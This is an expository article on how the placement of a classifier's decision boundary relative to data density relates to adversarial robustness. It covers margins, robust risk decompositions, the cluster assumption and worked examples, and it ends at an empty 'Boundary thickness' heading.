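# Decision Boundaries in Low-Density Regions and Adversarial Robustness

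## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. For example, it may label a photograph with the animal in it, or an email as "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its predicted labels fit a large set of examples. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label despite such alterations. It depends largely on where in the input space the classifier switches from one label to another, and on how much of the data lies nearby.

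### Two classes in the plane

Suppose a machine measures the length and width of seeds in millimetres to tell wheat (class 0) from rye (class 1), whose grains tend to be longer and slimmer. Each seed is a point x = (length, width) in the plane. One possible classifier, f, labels a seed "rye" if it is more than three times as long as it is wide, and "wheat" otherwise. The decision boundary of f is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. Here it is the line where length equals three times width, which divides the plane into two regions. A network that classifies images also has a decision boundary, but its input space has one dimension for every pixel value, and the boundary is a curved surface.

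The boundary is a property of the classifier. Where the seeds lie is a property of the data, and a probability distribution describes it. Let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of wheat and rye among all seeds, so that w₀ + w₁ = 1, and let ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) be the densities of the two classes, which measure how tightly the members of each class crowd around the point x. The products w₀ρ₀(x) and w₁ρ₁(x) are the class-weighted densities. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, write the data density as their sum:

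ρ(x) = w₀ρ₀(x) + w₁ρ₁(x).

Suppose a crop is three quarters wheat and one quarter rye, and that at the point representing a seed 7.0 mm long and 2.5 mm wide, ρ₀ is 0.2 per square millimetre and ρ₁ is 0.4. The class-weighted densities are 0.15 for wheat and 0.10 for rye, so ρ is 0.25. A patch of 0.01 square millimetres around the point holds about 0.25% of all seeds. Sixty per cent of the seeds in the patch are wheat, even though rye as a class is twice as concentrated there, because wheat is three times as common overall.

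A region is sparse, or low-density, if ρ is small there. Because ρ is the density of all classes combined, a region with hardly any rye but plenty of wheat is dense.

### Measuring a small change

An attacker alters an input by adding a list of changes δ, one for each coordinate, and a norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. In two dimensions, the points within a given distance of a seed form a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

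In the plane the two norms never differ by much, but with many coordinates they can differ widely and rank the same two changes in opposite order. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 under both. The faint change to the whole image is therefore smaller under ℓ∞ but larger under ℓ2. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, remarks that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception, though each explicitly defines what the attacker may do.

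The attack radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is a point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y. If the seed at (7.0, 2.5) is wheat, f labels it correctly, since 7.0 is less than three times 2.5. Adding 0.125 mm to the length and taking 0.125 mm from the width moves it to (7.125, 2.375), exactly on the boundary, and any further change in that direction makes f label it rye. The seed's margin, its distance to the boundary, is therefore 0.125 mm under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the nearest boundary point is (7.05, 2.35), about 0.158 mm away. An attacker with ε = 0.13 thus succeeds against this seed under ℓ∞ and fails under ℓ2, so a robustness figure means little without both the norm and the radius.

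The definition keeps the true label y fixed while the input changes. This is reasonable as long as ε is too small to change the input's true class. With a large enough ε, the attacker could turn a wheat grain into a convincing rye grain, and the definition would still count the label "rye" as an error.

### From spam filters to deep networks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004, two research groups showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Interest became widespread later, with deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction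 error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the dataset, misclassify it, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of an animal. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a panda. The original and altered pictures look identical to the human eye, but a network that classified the original correctly mislabels the altered one.

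Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the early explanations based on nonlinearity and overfitting and argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. Zhao gives the arithmetic behind this view. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding the results. An attacker with ℓ∞ radius ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights by choosing the sign of each coordinate's change. For 784 pixels with weights of size 1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 78.4, although no single pixel contributes more than 0.1.

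Attackers outside the laboratory do not always compute an optimal small change. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had instead cropped, masked or blurred images. The attacker who stays within ε is an idealisation that makes exact statements possible, but robustness in this sense does not guarantee robustness to changes such as cropping a logo.

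### Standard risk and robust risk

Let (X, Y) be an input and its true label, drawn at random from the data distribution. The standard risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an unchanged input,

R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y ),

and standard accuracy is one minus this. The robust risk is the probability that some permitted change leads to a wrong label,

R_ε(f) = P( f(X + δ) ≠ Y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ),

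and robust accuracy is one minus that. Because the attacker may also leave the input alone, robust risk is never smaller than standard risk. If a classifier mislabels 40 seeds in 1,000, and another 110 have the right label but sit close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across, the standard risk is 4 per cent and the robust risk 15 per cent.

Those 110 seeds are why the position of the boundary matters so much. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, contrast classification with predicting a continuous quantity, because in classification a small change to the input can carry it over a boundary and flip the label. They work with the probability that the classifier gives the opposite label to some point within the attack radius of an input. This probability, the susceptible mass, includes inputs that the classifier already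 mislabels. If 25 of the 40 mislabelled seeds also lie close to the boundary, the susceptible mass in the example is 135 in 1,000, or 13.5 per cent. For a given classifier and radius, it depends only on where the inputs lie and not on their true labels, so the relevant density is ρ, the density of all classes together.

Adversarial training aims at a low robust risk directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

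minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output fits the label y less well. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the most damaging permitted change to each training input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the network does well even on the inputs changed in this way.

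### The most accurate classifier

The Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible standard risk for a given data distribution. It has a simple form: at every point it picks the class with the larger class-weighted density. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, derives the minimum by treating each point separately, and for two classes the argument takes a few lines. If f labels the point x as wheat, its errors there are the rye seeds at x, which contribute w₁ρ₁(x). If it labels x as rye, its errors are the wheat seeds, which contribute w₀ρ₀(x). Standard risk is the total of these contributions over the whole plane:

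R(f) = ∫ c(x) dx, where c(x) = w₁ρ₁(x) if f(x) = 0, and c(x) = w₀ρ₀(x) if f(x) = 1.

The label at one point does not affect the contribution of any other point, so minimizing c(x) at each x separately minimizes the whole integral. This means choosing the label whose class has the larger weighted density at x. The lowest attainable standard risk is therefore the integral of the smaller of w₀ρ₀ and w₁ρ₁. For the seed at (7.0, 2.5), the label "wheat" contributes 0.10 and the label "rye" contributes 0.15, so the Bayes classifier chooses wheat.

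Where the densities vary continuously, the Bayes classifier's boundary lies where w₀ρ₀(x) = w₁ρ₁(x), so an input there is equally likely to belong to either class. The density ρ need not be small at the boundary, because the two weighted densities can be equal where both are high as well as where both are close to zero.

The point-by-point argument fails under attack because the label at x affects whether the attacker can succeed against each input within ε of x. A robust-optimal classifier is one with the lowest possible robust risk at a given ε. Frank and others call it an "adversarial Bayes classifier". García Trillos and Murray note that the adversarial problem typically has no explicit solution, whereas the Bayes classifier has one when the densities are known. Nobody knows the densities for photographs, and both optimal classifiers serve there as benchmarks for theory.

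### The claim

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, studied a training technique that replaces each certain label with a slightly uncertain one. Using a two-dimensional Gaussian example, they observed that potential adversarial examples lie around the decision boundary, at a distance that depends on ε. Under attack, they argued, it is therefore better to have a boundary that crosses regions of low density, or one that "spends the shortest possible time in regions of high density". They presented this as an observation about the example and did not prove it in general. It is related to the cluster assumption of semi-supervised learning, which states that class boundaries run through sparse regions.

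According to the remark, a good boundary either avoids the data or crosses them over a short distance. The integral of ρ over the decision boundary accounts for both. This is the density-weighted boundary area, which García Trillos and Murray call the weighted perimeter. In the plane, it is the boundary's length with each millimetre weighted by the density ρ around it. Three millimetres where ρ is 0.25 add 0.75 to the total, as do thirty millimetres where ρ is 0.025.

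The claim raises three questions. Is it true, and if so, under what conditions on the data and the attack radius? Does it conflict with accuracy, given that the Bayes classifier's boundary lies where the two classes' weighted densities are equal, even if many inputs fall there? Does it hold for real networks, whose boundaries lie in spaces of thousands of dimensions where no one can measure the density of the data directly?

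## Why adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary

An attack that changes a correctly labelled input x by at most ε can succeed exactly when the margin of x, its distance to the decision boundary, is at most ε. If some point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε has a different label, the straight line from x to x + δ crosses the boundary, so the margin is at most ε. Conversely, if the margin is less than ε, there are points with another label right beside the nearest boundary point, and the attacker can reach one of them. If the margin is exactly ε, the attacker can reach the boundary but may not be able to cross it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, count a change that ends exactly on the boundary as a success, and a margin of exactly ε has probability zero anyway when the data have a density.

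### The distance to a linear boundary

For a neural network there is usually no formula for the margin, but for a linear classifier there is. Such a classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, and its boundary is the set where s(x) = 0. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. The largest shift that a change of size 1 can produce is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖* = max of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

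A change of size r shifts the score by at most r‖w‖*. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to shift it by |s(x)|, so

margin of x = |s(x)| / ‖w‖*.

Under ℓ2, the best change points along w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. Under ℓ∞, the best change moves every coordinate as far as allowed, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The seed classifier's score is length minus three times width, so the seed at (7.0, 2.5) scores −0.5. The weights 1 and −3 have Euclidean length √10, and their absolute values sum to 4. Dividing 0.5 by each of these norms gives the margins of 0.158 mm and 0.125 mm found earlier. With more than two classes, Fawzi and colleagues apply the ℓ2 formula to each rival class, using the differences between the two classes' scores and weights, and take the smallest result.

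The ℓ∞ margin can be tiny when there are many coordinates. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 input values. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and an image has a score of 20. Its ℓ∞ margin is 20 / 3,072, or about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An attacker can bring the score to zero by changing every value by this amount in the direction that lowers the score. Changing only one value would require a change of 20, which is impossible because the values lie between 0 and 1.

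The margin shrinks as inputs are added only if the score grows more slowly than the number of inputs. If every additional pixel contributed the same evidence for the right class, the score would grow as fast as the attacker's effect on it, and the margin would not shrink. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier, the attack almost always changed the score by more than its original size. The classifier, a logistic regression, distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6 per cent, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99 per cent.

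### Splitting the robust risk

An input counts towards the robust risk for one of two reasons. Either the classifier mislabels it before any attack, or the classifier labels it correctly but its margin is at most ε. No input falls under both descriptions, so the probabilities add up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write

R_ε(f) = R(f) + P( f(X) = Y and X lies within ε of the boundary ).

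In the seed example, this is 15 per cent = 4 per cent + 11 per cent. The equation holds for every classifier, norm and data distribution, and its two terms became the basis of a training loss called TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also regard it as a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples, since it shows that classifiers are vulnerable because much of the data lies near their boundaries. That description is correct, but the equation only counts errors and holds equally for a robust classifier, so it doesn't explain why so much data should lie near the boundary of a trained network.

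The second term depends on the true labels, whereas the claim about low-density regions concerns ρ, which ignores them. The label-free counterpart of this term is the susceptible mass, written B_ε(f) below. Zhang, Peng and Yang proved that the susceptible mass can replace the second term at the cost of at most a factor of two. They measure both risks from the lowest possible standard risk, that of the Bayes classifier f*. The excess standard risk is E₀(f) = R(f) − R(f*), and the excess robust risk is E_ε(f) = R_ε(f) − R(f*). For two classes,

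½ [ E₀(f) + B_ε(f) ] ≤ E_ε(f) ≤ E₀(f) + B_ε(f).

The proof treats each point x separately. Let p be the share of the less common class among inputs at x. Then p is at most ½, and even the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability p.

- If no point within ε of x has a different label, the attack achieves nothing at x. The point then contributes equally to the excess standard risk and the excess robust risk, and nothing to the susceptible mass.
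- If f gives both labels within ε of x, the attacker can cause an error whichever label is the true one. The robust error at x is 1, and its excess is 1 − p. The sum E₀ + B_ε receives 1 from this point if f agrees with the Bayes classifier there, and 2 − 2p if it disagrees. In both cases, 1 − p is at least half of the sum and no more than the whole.

If the best possible classifier of seeds has a standard risk of 3 per cent, the classifier with 4 per cent has an excess standard risk of 1 point. Its susceptible mass is 13.5 points, so its excess robust risk must lie between 7.25 and 14.5 points. The actual figure is 15 − 3 = 12 points. The upper bound is nearly exact when the classes hardly mix near the boundary, because the classifier then labels almost every susceptible input correctly and an attacker can turn each of these into an error. Where the classes mix evenly, half of the susceptible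 inputs are already misclassified, so the attacker can add errors only from the other half.

Zhang, Peng and Yang use the inequality to work out how fast the excess robust risk can fall as the training set grows. The inequality also extends the low-density claim to every attack radius. For its risk under attack to come close to the Bayes classifier's standard risk, a classifier needs a low excess standard risk and little data within ε of its boundary.

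### The boundary term for a small attack radius

For a very small ε, the amount of data in this band depends only on the density at the boundary itself. Suppose that the boundary is smooth, the class densities are continuous and the attacker's changes are measured in ℓ2. The band then extends a distance ε to each side, so its full thickness is 2ε. A small piece of boundary with area a, where the density is ρ, has about 2ε·a·ρ of the data around it. Adding up all the pieces gives

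B_ε(f) ≈ 2ε ∫ ρ over the boundary,

which is 2ε times the density-weighted boundary area.

The robust risk rises by less, because only correctly labelled inputs give the attacker anything to gain. On the side that f labels "wheat", the correctly labelled seeds are wheat, with class-weighted density w₀ρ₀, and this side of the band has thickness ε. On the "rye" side, they are rye, with class-weighted density w₁ρ₁. Therefore

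R_ε(f) − R(f) ≈ ε ∫ w₀ρ₀ + ε ∫ w₁ρ₁ = ε ∫ ρ over the boundary.

The robust risk thus exceeds the standard risk by ε times the density-weighted boundary area, which is half the susceptible mass. The other half is rye and wheat on the wrong side of the boundary, which f mislabels even without an attack. The two halves are equal for any smooth boundary, even a badly placed one, because the band is so thin that each class is about as dense on one side as on the other.

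Under ℓ∞ the band is thicker. Its half-thickness at a boundary point is again ε times the dual norm of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and here the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's coordinates. With 3,072 input dimensions, this sum can be as large as √3,072, or about 55.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed how to keep an equation of this form exact at every radius. They replaced the density-weighted boundary area with a "nonlocal perimeter", which accounts for the data within ε of the boundary rather than only on it. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, then proved that the nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges to the density-weighted boundary area as ε shrinks to zero, if the densities are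 continuous. Mathematicians use Gamma-convergence to show that solutions of a sequence of minimisation problems approach a solution of the limiting problem. The theorem assumes a bounded domain in which ρ stays above some positive level, so it does not cover data with a completely empty gap between the classes.

Bungert and Stinson also allow discontinuous densities, and for these densities the factor of two can disappear. Suppose wheat is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0, rye is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the two are equally common. The density ρ is then ½ throughout. A boundary at 0 labels every unchanged input correctly, including those in the band. The robust risk therefore equals the whole susceptible mass, ε, whereas the formula for continuous densities would give ε/2.

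### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose two classes are equally common, and a single measurement is normally distributed with variance 1 in each, with mean −1 in class 0 and +1 in class 1. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 when the measurement is above 0. It mislabels members of class 1 that fall more than one standard deviation below their mean and, by symmetry, members of class 0 that fall more than one above theirs, so the standard risk is 15.9 per cent. An attacker with ε = 0.1 also succeeds against members of class 1 between 0 and 0.1 and members of class 0 between −0.1 and 0, which makes the robust risk 18.4 per cent.

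In one dimension, the boundary is a single point, and the density-weighted boundary area is the density at that point. For a boundary at 0, that density is 0.242, so the formula gives a rise of 0.1 × 0.242, or 2.4 percentage points, compared with an exact rise of 2.5. The table compares the exact values with the formulas at several radii, in percentage points.

| ε | Rise in risk, exact | Rise, formula | Susceptible mass, exact | Susceptible mass, formula |
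|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | 2.42 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | 14.99 | 12.10 | 24.17 | 24.20 |
| 1 | 34.13 | 24.20 | 47.72 | 48.39 |

The formula underestimates the rise at larger radii because each class becomes denser towards its centre, and a larger radius lets the attacker reach further into it.

Moving the class centres apart to −2 and +2 lowers the density at the threshold to 0.054, and the exact rise in risk at ε = 0.1 drops from 2.5 points to 0.6. This is the effect the low-density claim describes. But low density at the boundary is not enough by itself. With the original classes and a threshold at 3, few inputs lie near the boundary and the attack adds only a quarter of a point, yet the standard risk is already 48.9 per cent.

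### Do adversarial examples cluster at the boundary?

The altered inputs also lie near the boundary, and to some extent they must. If x has margin m and x′ is an adversarial example within ε of it, the line segment between them crosses the boundary at least m away from x. The rest of the segment is at most ε − m long, so x′ lies within ε − m of the boundary, regardless of how the attacker found it.

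Within that limit, the position of x′ depends on the attack's objective. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), distinguishes attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the label from attacks that raise the loss as much as possible within ε. The first kind stops at the boundary or just beyond it, so its results cluster there by design. The second kind can continue past the boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel of handwritten digits by 0.25 in the direction that increased the loss, a neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On the boundary between two classes, the two leading labels are tied at no more than 50 per cent each, so most of the misclassified images were well past it.

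He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, moved outwards from each normal or attacked image in many random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and measured the distance at which the predicted label changed. For images from a smallest-change attack, the boundary was close in most directions, with the original class on the other side. A defence can therefore classify 100 slightly altered copies of an image and take the majority label. On handwritten digits, this raised accuracy against the smallest-change attack from 0 to 95 per cent.

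He and colleagues then designed an attack to place adversarial examples some distance from the surrounding boundary. On average, it changed digits about twice as much and CIFAR-10 images about 40 per cent more. The majority vote correctly classified 1 per cent of the resulting digits and 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. Even these examples were less resistant to random noise than normal images, and a second classifier could tell the two apart with 90.4 per cent accuracy from the boundary distances and the neighbouring classes. Adversarial examples therefore do tend to lie close to the boundary, but an attacker can weaken this tendency by making moderately larger changes to the images.

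Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, found a similar result using persistence, the largest amount of random noise at which at least 70 per cent of an image's noisy copies keep its label. For a convolutional network (a standard design for images) trained on handwritten digits, average persistence was 0.78 for natural images and 0.08 for adversarial ones. For VGG16, a larger network trained on photographs, it was 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. Very simple networks were an exception. In the most strongly regularised single-layer network, adversarial images had a persistence of 12.2, against 1.9 for natural ones. Fooling that network took such large changes that the altered images ended up deep inside the wrong region.

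Near a flat boundary, persistence is about 1.9 times the distance to the boundary on either side, so any example that has only just crossed would have low persistence. Because low persistence alone therefore can't show whether the boundary is curved, Bell and colleagues also followed a straight path from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply around the crossing point, whereas a flat boundary would have given similar values just before and just after it. They infer that the boundary curves so that the natural image's class occupies more of the nearby space than the adversarial image's class.

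### Random changes of the same size

An input very close to the boundary can still withstand a lot of random noise. In the example with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, the attacker needed to move every value by 0.0065 to shift the score by 20. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the moves cancel out. The score then typically shifts by 0.0065 × √3,072, or 0.36, about one fifty-fifth of what the attacker needs.

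Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version for ℓ2. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/√d perpendicular to a flat boundary. A random change must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to reach the boundary. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d scaling for linear classifiers with random weights under uniform and Gaussian noise.

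An attacker who can choose the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a change √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one, compared with √d times for a single random direction. If the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions, the factor is only ten. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four trained image classifiers, using subspaces with between 1 and 100 per cent of the dimensions. The average measured lengths were within 10 per cent of the prediction, which suggests that the boundaries of these networks are fairly flat near the data.

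The same geometry also means that a small error rate under heavy noise implies an error close to the original image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates this distance for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a typical ℓ2 length of 5.54. If such noise causes an error 1 per cent of the time, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. Several trained networks came close to this linear relationship, though individual images could deviate substantially from it. For one CIFAR-10 image, the linear model predicted that the nearest error was 0.081 away, while an attack found one at 0.159.

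Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original images than the networks' error rates on noisy images would suggest, and that no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, supports part of this. It implies that, for a given error rate in Gaussian noise, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy image as far from the nearest error as possible. However, the theorem gives no such guarantee for the clean image to which the noise is added.

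### The classifier's boundary and the true one

All these results concern the classifier's decision boundary, which may be far from where the true class changes. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) distinguished the two boundaries by having a network classify artificial images of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. They generated each curve from a few parameters using a known formula, so they could compute its true label and estimate how far its parameters were from a change of label.

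After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75 per cent accurate. Of its ordinary errors, 53 per cent were on images within the smallest distance tested from the true boundary, although only 6 per cent of all images were that close. Adversarial changes to the pixels with an ℓ2 norm of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86 per cent and succeeded on images both near the true boundary and far from it. When the attacker could alter only the curve's parameters, so that every altered image still showed a genuine curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8 per cent.

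Almost all the altered images were ones that the generating formula could not have produced. The network's boundary therefore ran close to nearly every image, but through a part of the input space with hardly any data. The small-ε formula is a poor guide in such a case. Because the density on the boundary is close to zero, the formula gives almost no increase in risk. That is correct for a small enough ε, but at ε = 0.15 the attacker can reach the boundary from most of the data. A boundary in an empty region protects the inputs only if the region is wide enough to keep the boundary out of the attacker's reach.

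## Low density and large margin: what each notion means

Researchers often use "low density" and "large margin" interchangeably, but the decision boundary in Kindermans and Staats's experiment lay in a low-density region without having a large margin. The low-density idea comes from earlier work on learning accurate classifiers from few labels, where the difference mattered less.

### The cluster assumption

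An expert has to identify seeds one at a time, whereas a machine can measure thousands. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Suppose the machine has measured 1,000 seeds and the expert has identified four of them. The other 996 show how the data density ρ varies across the plane, but not how ρ divides into the class-weighted densities of wheat and rye. They help train the classifier only if ρ is related to the labels.

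The usual choice is the cluster assumption, which *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) credits to work by Seeger in 2000. *Measure Based Regularization* (Bousquet, Chapelle and Hein, 2003) states that two points should share a label if a path through dense data joins them. A boundary through the middle of a clump would separate points that should share a label, so class boundaries should run through sparse regions. If the seeds form two separate clumps, one label in each may be enough to classify them all.

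Bousquet and colleagues used the low-density assumption to define a new distance measure. They divided the length of each small step by √ρ, where ρ is the data density, so a step through data four times as dense counts half as much. This puts points in the same clump close together and points on opposite sides of a sparse gap far apart. They also derived a penalty on classifiers whose scores change quickly where data are dense. On an artificial dataset of two crescents, with two labelled points and 200 unlabelled ones, the penalty moved the boundary into the gap between the crescents. Their experiments on real data failed, possibly because in more than two dimensions the penalty can be zero even for a function that jumps abruptly.

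The cluster assumption can also be false. In the earlier example with class means of −1 and +1, the two bell curves merge into a single hump that is highest at 0, where the Bayes classifier has its boundary. A method that looks for sparse regions would move the threshold away from the most accurate position. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015) points out that the assumption is difficult to verify when labels are few, which is when a semi-supervised method relies on it most.

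### The transductive support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions. Among the hyperplanes that separate the labelled examples, it chooses the one farthest from the nearest example. The transductive support vector machine, an idea that goes back to Vapnik and Sterin in 1977, is also designed to keep the hyperplane far from the unlabelled examples.

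Suppose a single measurement is 0 for a labelled wheat seed and 10 for a labelled rye seed. An ordinary support vector machine puts the threshold halfway, at 5. If there are also unlabelled seeds at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the widest gap is between 6 and 9, so the transductive machine moves the threshold to 7.5 and labels the seeds from 1 to 6 as wheat. In practice the method also needs a rule against giving almost all the unlabelled examples the same label, because a boundary at the far edge of the data can have a wide margin too.

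In *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, Chapelle and Zien (2005) built three training methods on the cluster assumption. The first computes distances that emphasise the sparse regions between clusters, then trains an ordinary support vector machine. The second optimises the transductive objective by gradient descent, and the third combines both techniques. They report that the second and third methods were more accurate than competing methods.

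Semi-supervised methods favour boundaries in sparse regions to improve accuracy when labels are few, because a sparse region is evidence about where the true label changes. Resistance to attack is a separate reason to prefer sparse regions, and it applies even if every training example has a label. One training method can serve both aims. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a way to enforce the cluster assumption by penalising changes in a network's output within ε of each input.

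### Minimum margin and average margin

A classifier has a margin for each input, so "the margin" of a classifier must be a summary of these values. The minimum margin is the smallest margin in a dataset, and the average margin is the mean. Support vector machines maximise the minimum margin.

Both numbers summarise the same curve. Let B_r(f) be the susceptible mass at radius r, the share of inputs whose margin is at most r. For a classifier that labels all the data correctly, the minimum margin is the radius at which this curve first rises above zero. The average margin is the area between the curve and 1:

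average margin = ∫ (1 − B_r(f)) dr, from r = 0 to infinity.

An input with margin m counts toward 1 − B_r at every radius below m and at none above it, so it contributes m to the area.

The minimum and average margins can favour different boundaries. Suppose 98 per cent of class 1 lies at (4, 0) and 2 per cent at (0.5, 1), while class 0 is split in the same proportions between (−4, 0) and (−0.5, −1). The vertical line x₁ = 0 and the tilted line 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 0 both separate the classes. A support vector machine produces the tilted one.

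| | Vertical line | Tilted line |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin (ℓ2) | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Average margin (ℓ2) | 3.93 | 1.78 |
| Susceptible mass at ε = 1 | 2% | 0% |
| Susceptible mass at ε = 2 | 2% | 100% |

The tilted line is more than twice as far from the rare points as the vertical line is, but much closer to all the other points. An attacker with radius 1 can reach 2 per cent of the data if the classifier uses the vertical line and none if it uses the tilted line. With radius 2, the attacker can still reach only 2 per cent with the vertical line, but can reach every input with the tilted line.

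Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found the same tension in trained classifiers. They started from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about data that a hyperplane can separate. For common losses such as the logistic loss, gradient descent with a small step size eventually approaches the support vector machine's hyperplane, so ordinary training maximises the minimum margin even though the loss doesn't explicitly include that goal. Wu and Yu asked what happens to the average margin during training.

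They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, which a hyperplane can separate perfectly. Because the classifier is linear, they could compute every margin exactly. The minimum margin rose towards the support vector machine's value, as the theorem predicts. The average margin dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. It fell on both training and test images, and the smallest image changes that altered the classifier's prediction became harder to see.

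Wu and Yu then trained six models on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10: two logistic regressions, two networks with one hidden layer and two convolutional networks. Across 500 randomly chosen images, the minimum margin again rose while the average fell. After ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer had an average ℓ2 margin of 0.17, and an attack with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy from 54.0 to 16.8 per cent. A version trained to have a larger average margin reached 0.54, and the same attack reduced its accuracy from 50.4 to 39.1 per cent.

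The margins of the networks are less certain than those of the linear classifiers. Wu and Yu estimated them from below by dividing the difference between two class scores by the steepest rate of change they found nearby. This gave an average margin of 1.01 for the convolutional network with standard training on digits. Yet the network still classified 87.5 per cent of the images correctly under an attack with ε = 2. If those images had margins above 2, they alone would raise the average to at least 1.75. Either the estimate was much too low or the attack failed to find many adversarial examples.

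An independent measurement supports the trend, though not the exact values. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, which can overestimate a margin but not underestimate it. The average margin on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 peaked after the first pass through the training data and then declined, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Two methods that err in opposite directions are unlikely to show the same decline by accident. Mickisch and colleagues also found that adversarial training greatly reduced the decline in networks of the same design, so a lack of capacity does not explain it.

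Raising the minimum margin does not always require lowering the average margin. Wu and Yu note that the conflict disappears on suitably symmetric datasets, and they present the conflict as an observation about real data, not a theorem. A large average margin also does not guarantee robustness. If half of the inputs have a margin of 0.05 and half have a margin of 10, the average is about 5, but an attacker with ε = 0.1 can push half of the inputs across the boundary. Wu and Yu's training method caps each margin at a chosen value so that a few distant inputs cannot dominate the average.

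### Boundary thickness

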